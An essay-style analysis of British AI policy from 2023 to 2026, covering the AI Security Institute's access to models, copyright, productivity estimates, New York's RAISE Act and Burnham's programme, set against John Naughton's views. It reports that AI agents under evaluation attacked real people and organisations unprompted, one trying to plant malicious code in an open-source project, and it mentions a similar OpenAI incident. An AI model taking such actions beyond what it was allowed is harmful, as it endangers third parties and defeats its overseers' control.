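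The AI Security Institute also found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If this holds, a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself gives everyone else about half a year to prepare before an open-weight model matches it. The finding also complicates Naughton's defence of open-source AI against the incumbents, because the openness that weakens their control also makes these cyber abilities available to anyone.

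The institute's researchers do not learn how developers train the leading models, so the institute has to trust the companies. The public has to trust the institute in roughly the same way, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

### Access without a legal right

The institute has never had the power to make a company hand over a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Times that the voluntary testing agreements would become compulsory. He was confident that Trump would not object.

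The law has not appeared. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That leaves room for an exception for frontier systems. In August Narayan was still defending voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported.

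The voluntary system seemed to work for a while. In June 2026 a government spokesperson told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Anthropic's Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Its stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to a Reuters report, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

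Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Trump administration withdrew its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treated the withdrawal as a sign that Washington was softening towards international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer count on access, and suggested it focus more on work that doesn't depend on early access, such as setting standards for private testing firms.

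Naughton's critics can fairly say that the companies cooperated for almost three years without a law. But the September episode weakens the defenders' case more than a company's refusal would have, because it showed that the British arrangement needed the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies. Chace partly foresaw this in 2023, when he wrote that the rules would be made "where the roads and the cars are made".

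A British law would help only up to a point. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give the companies a reason to argue with Washington on the institute's behalf. But if the White House insisted, the companies might launch late in Britain or not at all, which would also hurt British users.

### The institute's own accident

In the summer of 2026 the institute's testers came under investigation. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attacked real people and organisations without being told to. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute knew of no harm from the attacks but called the episode "a serious security incident".

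The institute promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of its tests, and a review of how it designs them. Critics quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) thought the models obviously should never have had access to the open internet, especially after OpenAI's similar accident with Hugging Face. Others doubted that the test showed AI going "rogue". Martin defended the institute on his blog, praising it for taking responsibility and for its candid account.

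Candour after an accident is welcome, but outsiders still need a way to hold the institute to account. An article in Fortune that August called for more scrutiny of it. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away. MPs wanted its evidence for an inquiry into AI and work. Parliament should find it easier to meet a body whose purpose is to inform the government about AI.

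### The position in late 2026

By the autumn, ministers were describing the problem in terms closer to Naughton's, calling frontier AI "a question of democratic power" as well as of national security (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 29 November, de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could begin to advance faster than people's ability to control them, but added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

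Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and credited Sunak with founding the institute. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked whether the companies would go along with the government's principles, given Anthropic's recent redactions. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies directly and that even some of them now thought governments should intervene. Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

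Burnham plans to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under its four principles, people would keep control of AI, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentioned another £500 million, to be shared between testing frontier AI and protecting public services from cyber-attacks. Burnham offered the companies the institute's help with independent evaluations and asked them to be transparent, but he did not announce a law requiring them to accept.

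## Naughton on Labour's AI strategy, 2025 to 2026

Keir Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, and Naughton responded six days later in "Cringing before the tech giants". He found much of the plan sensible but was bothered by its author's business interests, a recommendation on copyright, the size of the promised economic gains and, above all, the government's manner towards the companies it hoped to attract.

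### The plan and its author

Matt Clifford wanted Britain to build AI as well as buy it. He recommended a twenty-fold increase in the state's computing capacity for AI research by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" where data centres could get planning permission and electricity sooner, and a National Data Library to open up public data. He also proposed a new unit to help British AI companies grow. Much of this should appeal to someone who worries about a few American corporations, because a country with its own computers and AI companies depends less on those corporations.

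Clifford also co-founded Entrepreneurs First, which invests in technology start-ups, and Naughton was uneasy about someone with such interests writing the government's policy. The conflict of interest is real but differs from the one Naughton described in 2023. An investor in young companies gains from public spending on computing and from looser rules on data. He has less reason to protect OpenAI or Google, which may compete with the companies he backs.

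Starmer then made Clifford his adviser on AI, so the plan's author was also helping to carry it out. Clifford left that job in the summer of 2025 for personal reasons, but the plan remained government policy.

### Humility towards the companies

Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, had said that governments should show a "sense of humility" towards the largest technology companies and use statecraft with them, much as they do with other countries. Naughton thought this was grovelling. An elected minister who treats a company like a foreign power has arguably conceded that he has no authority over it.

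Kyle's reasoning was about money. If Britain wanted large AI data centres soon, someone else had to pay for most of them. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, while the British government's entire research and development budget for 2025–26 was about £20 billion. Labour had also worsened Britain's shortage of computing power in August 2024 by shelving £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised but, according to Labour, not funded. It revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, the following June.

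But a minister who needs a company's money does not have to be humble towards it. Statecraft usually means bargaining hard, and Kyle could have done that while still treating the companies as powerful. Britain has things they want, including a large market, skilled researchers and a health service with records on almost the whole population.

In July 2025 Kyle and Sam Altman signed a non-binding memorandum in which the government and OpenAI agreed to explore building infrastructure in Britain and using AI in public services. The Tech Prosperity Deal followed in September, during Donald Trump's state visit. The government said that American technology companies had committed £31 billion to Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. Nick Clegg, who had left Meta, complained that such deals deepened Britain's dependence on American technology.

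OpenAI's part of the announcement was Stargate UK, a data-centre project with the chip maker Nvidia and the British company Nscale. It was to start with up to 8,000 of Nvidia's AI chips and might grow to 31,000. In December 2025 the US government suspended work on the Tech Prosperity Deal amid a wider trade dispute, and in 2026 OpenAI shelved Stargate UK.

This record is awkward for Kyle, because courtesy did not secure the investment. It also does not show that Britain gave away much, because Britain still had its digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American companies, when Washington suspended the deal. The better evidence of deference is that Labour has not introduced the law on frontier AI it promised in its manifesto.

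### Copyright

Recommendation 24 of the plan was to reform the rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of work, so that they were "at least as competitive as the EU". Since 2014 British copyright law has allowed such mining without permission only for non-commercial research. The EU also allows it for commercial purposes, unless the owner of the work has opted out. Ministers were already consulting on a similar exception, their preferred option.

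Naughton objected to the recommendation. An opt-out lets a company copy a picture unless the artist finds out how to refuse and does so, whereas a licence requires the company to ask first. The change would also have helped the large AI developers that he thought had taken artists' work without permission.

The artists largely won the argument. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Of those who used its online survey, only 3% supported the government's preferred option, while about 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case. The House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill over the issue in 2025, until ministers agreed to report on copyright and AI. When they reported in March 2026, they said they no longer had a preferred option, so the government was not simply doing what the technology companies wanted.

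Keeping the old law may protect artists less than it seems to. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy. A company can therefore train a model abroad and sell it to British users. Strong copyright would give artists little power over American developers unless Parliament closed that gap.

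### How quickly the gains would come

Starmer's government cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise British productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. Naughton expected much slower progress and relied on two economists based in the United States. Robert Gordon has argued that computers and the internet sped up American productivity growth for only about a decade. Daron Acemoglu made a calculation about AI itself in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

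Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years. This comes to 4.6% of all tasks. He took the average saving in labour costs on those tasks to be 27%, or about 14.4% of their total cost. The effect on productivity is roughly the product of the two:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

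Growth of 1.5% a year would add up to about 16% over the same period. The two figures are for different measures of productivity and different countries, but those differences can't explain such a large gap.

Acemoglu's result depends heavily on how much AI can do, and he took his figures from early studies. If companies could profitably use today's models for three times as many tasks, the gain would also triple, to about 2%, still far below the IMF's figure. But his estimate includes only savings on existing work, so it could be far too low if AI speeds up scientific research or leads to important new products.

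British evidence does not yet settle the matter. The 20,000 civil servants in a government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial and found no evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. In June 2026 the UK government acknowledged in *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the prospectus for a new research body, that evidence of effects on whole companies or the economy "remains limited". Naughton's prediction has therefore held up for its first year and a half, but the absence of a visible boom is weak evidence about the next ten years, especially when economists are still working out how to measure such a boom.

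### A ban borrowed from New York

In July 2026, Naughton published a king's speech for Andy Burnham that sets out six principles. The first, "reclaiming democratic sovereignty", contains his most specific demand, a law that would require companies to disclose alarming incidents and stop them from releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Naughton put that phrase in quotation marks without saying where he had found it. It comes from a New York bill, the RAISE Act. Under the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

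- by helping someone to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it

Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have fined them up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York had dropped the ban by the time Naughton proposed it for Britain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed it first among the differences between the New York bill and a similar California bill. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature then removed it in negotiations, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law she signed in December 2025 still requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents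 within 72 hours. But Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that it does not explicitly require any particular test. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

Even the original ban would not have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because the legislators excluded model evaluation from their definition of deployment and OpenAI was only testing its models at the time. The reporting rule would have been more useful because it covered a model that acted without a user's request, provided the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. To follow Naughton's advice, Burnham would need rules for testing as well as release. He would also have to decide who judges whether a risk is "unreasonable", which the New York bill left undefined.

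### Changes since 2023

In 2023 Naughton treated the belief that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed as part of a moral panic. A week before his king's speech, he compared AI to the steam train in J.M.W. Turner's painting *Rain, Steam, and Speed* in his column *What links AI and JMW Turner?* (Naughton, 2026). The column's subheading describes a technology "hurtling towards us at an alarming rate", though an editor may have written it.

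His proposals are better evidence that he had changed his mind. The harms in the New York bill, such as weapons of mass destruction and models that commit crimes on their own, are close to those that worried the delegates at Bletchley. Banning the release of dangerous models also makes little sense unless some models might be dangerous.

Like Joe Biden's executive order, which Naughton had criticised, the bill singles out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that Sinofsky suspected the incumbents of suggesting. But the New York legislators applied the rules only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. This reduced the danger of regulatory capture, because a small rival would not have needed a department of lawyers to comply.

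Naughton's view of the companies has hardly changed. He still presents safety rules as a way to keep elected governments stronger than corporations, and he warns of a new "aristocracy" of technology oligarchs. He does not mention extinction or withdraw his earlier charge of panic. He still doubts much of what people say about AI, and wants official statistics to counter both misinformation and "industry propaganda". But he now accepts that the state should prepare for severe harm, which was much of Sunak's case for the summit.

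### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Naughton distinguishes between AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited using its model Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred federal contractors from using its technology in government work.

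In a blog post of 2 March 2026, Naughton called the punishment "a very good reason for supporting Anthropic" and for paying for Claude. In his post *Monday 16 March, 2026*, he told readers to delete the ChatGPT app and recommended Claude as less "ethically challenged" and, in his experience, better.

This is hard to reconcile with his principle that the democratic process must be more powerful than the corporations, because Anthropic was a private company refusing the demands of an elected government. Naughton could reply that a supplier may turn down a contract, and that a government that punishes it for this is abusing its power. That is a reasonable answer, but it means he does not always want governments to win. It also makes his case depend partly on how a company behaves, whereas his 2023 argument was about how much power the companies had. Anthropic's good conduct towards the Pentagon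 did not stop it from later withholding evidence from the British public, when it redacted METR's findings.

### Burnham's first months

By the start of December 2026, about four months after Burnham became prime minister, his government had not fully met any of Naughton's six principles. It had come closest on public services and measurement.

Labour's language on AI changed sharply in November. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that Byrne published. Attackers had also just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Burnham thought AI tools had probably made that attack possible. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was advising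 people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks.

Burnham is setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and calls the G20 agreement he is seeking the "Manchester Compact". He said that elected governments must shape the technology's future, which is close to Naughton's first principle. He also suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, a form of supervision that Naughton had not asked for. All of this is still voluntary for developers. The Prime Minister's Office also promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help after an attack on a hospital, but it would not govern which models developers may release.

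Naughton's second principle was to use AI to help public officials rather than replace them. He wanted it to shorten hospital waiting times, help people claim benefits and match a backlog of about 80,000 criminal cases to available courtrooms. In August the government announced a competition for British start-ups to improve public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). The competition fits his principle fairly well, although it is too early to know what the money will achieve.

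The government also still relies on the large American companies. In October it announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is nominally up to twice the public contribution, but the companies set the price of the credits, so the real cost to them may be much lower. In the same announcement, Narayan said that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

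Naughton wanted a law making data centre operators pay for the extra grid capacity they need and give substantial money to the places where they build. In June, Starmer's government had instead promised £5 million of public money for each AI Growth Zone to help local businesses adopt AI and train workers, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Burnham's November programme did not include a charge on operators.

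Naughton's fourth principle was a "grand bargain" that would give voters a stake in the profits of AI and the people it disrupted a share of the gains. The Treasury has added £60 million to a fund that invests directly in British AI companies, and the public could benefit if one of them does very well. But the fund gives voters no share in the American companies that dominate the market, and the government has not promised to pay any profits to workers who lose their jobs. As for artists, the government's retreat on copyright came under Starmer, and Burnham's four principles for AI do not mention the subject.

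The sixth principle, reliable public information, was partly in place before Naughton wrote about it. The "new AI Economics Institute" in his speech is a real body that the Treasury and the science department set up on 8 June 2026. It studies AI's effects on jobs, productivity and growth, but does not set policy. Its chair, Simon Johnson, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu and wrote a book with him on how powerful people shape technology to their own advantage. Burnham's government has since announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute.

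Naughton wanted the two institutes to publish independent figures on employment, energy use and the environment. The Economics Institute's remit does not include energy or the environment, and the AI Security Institute mainly tests models. Independence may be harder to secure. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says that AI companies can see how people use their tools at a scale that others cannot, and announces a working group with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Officials plan to publish only "selected analysis". The institute will be able to compare the AI companies' data with government records and data from more than 20 other large employers, but the AI companies will still decide how much of their data it sees.
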